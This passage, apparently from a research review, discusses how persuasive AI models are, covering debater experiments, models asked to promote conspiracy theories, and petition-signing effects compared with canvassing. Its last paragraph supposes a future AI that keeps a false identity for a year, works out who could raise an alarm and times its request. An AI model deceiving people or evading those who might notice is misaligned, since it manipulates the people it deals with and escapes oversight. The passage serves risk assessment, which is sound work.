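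Newer models aren't consistently more persuasive, either. The models in the debater experiments of 2026 moved opinions only a point or two further than GPT-4o had in 2025. Even that increase is uncertain, because the debaters had picked issues on which they expected people to be persuadable. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the most persuasive models in those experiments were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. Opus 4.1 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out months later. But when Costello and colleagues asked models to promote conspiracy theories, three newer ones raised belief more than GPT-4o had.

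If AI's advantage comes from making more factual claims, that advantage may be close to a limit set by how fast people read. In the debater experiments, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which would take about eight minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes across human and AI persuaders, and participants also had to write their own replies in that time. A faster AI would mostly produce text that participants didn't have time to read.

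An AI might be able to persuade as well with fewer, better claims, but that depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues can't yet tell. If every claim adds a little, reading time is the main constraint, and the AI needs longer access to the target. If a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing, an AI that knew the person well could start with that argument, but the rest of the list would add little. If people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, they might learn to stop doing so.

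There is even less sign that AI could have much larger effects on behaviour. All eight petition strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing, and found that their AI's effects were similar to those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing, and in many cases larger. The experiments differed a lot, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI matches or only somewhat exceeds what people already achieve.

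All these trends come from short conversations with strangers about fairly harmless acts. A far more capable AI might differ most from current ones in abilities that such conversations hardly use, such as keeping a false identity consistent for a year, working out who could raise an alarm, and waiting for the right moment to ask. A model could improve greatly at all of these and still move opinions on the state pension age by 13 points. To measure this progress, researchers would have to give successive models the same task over several months, with targets who were free to leave and to ask others for advice.
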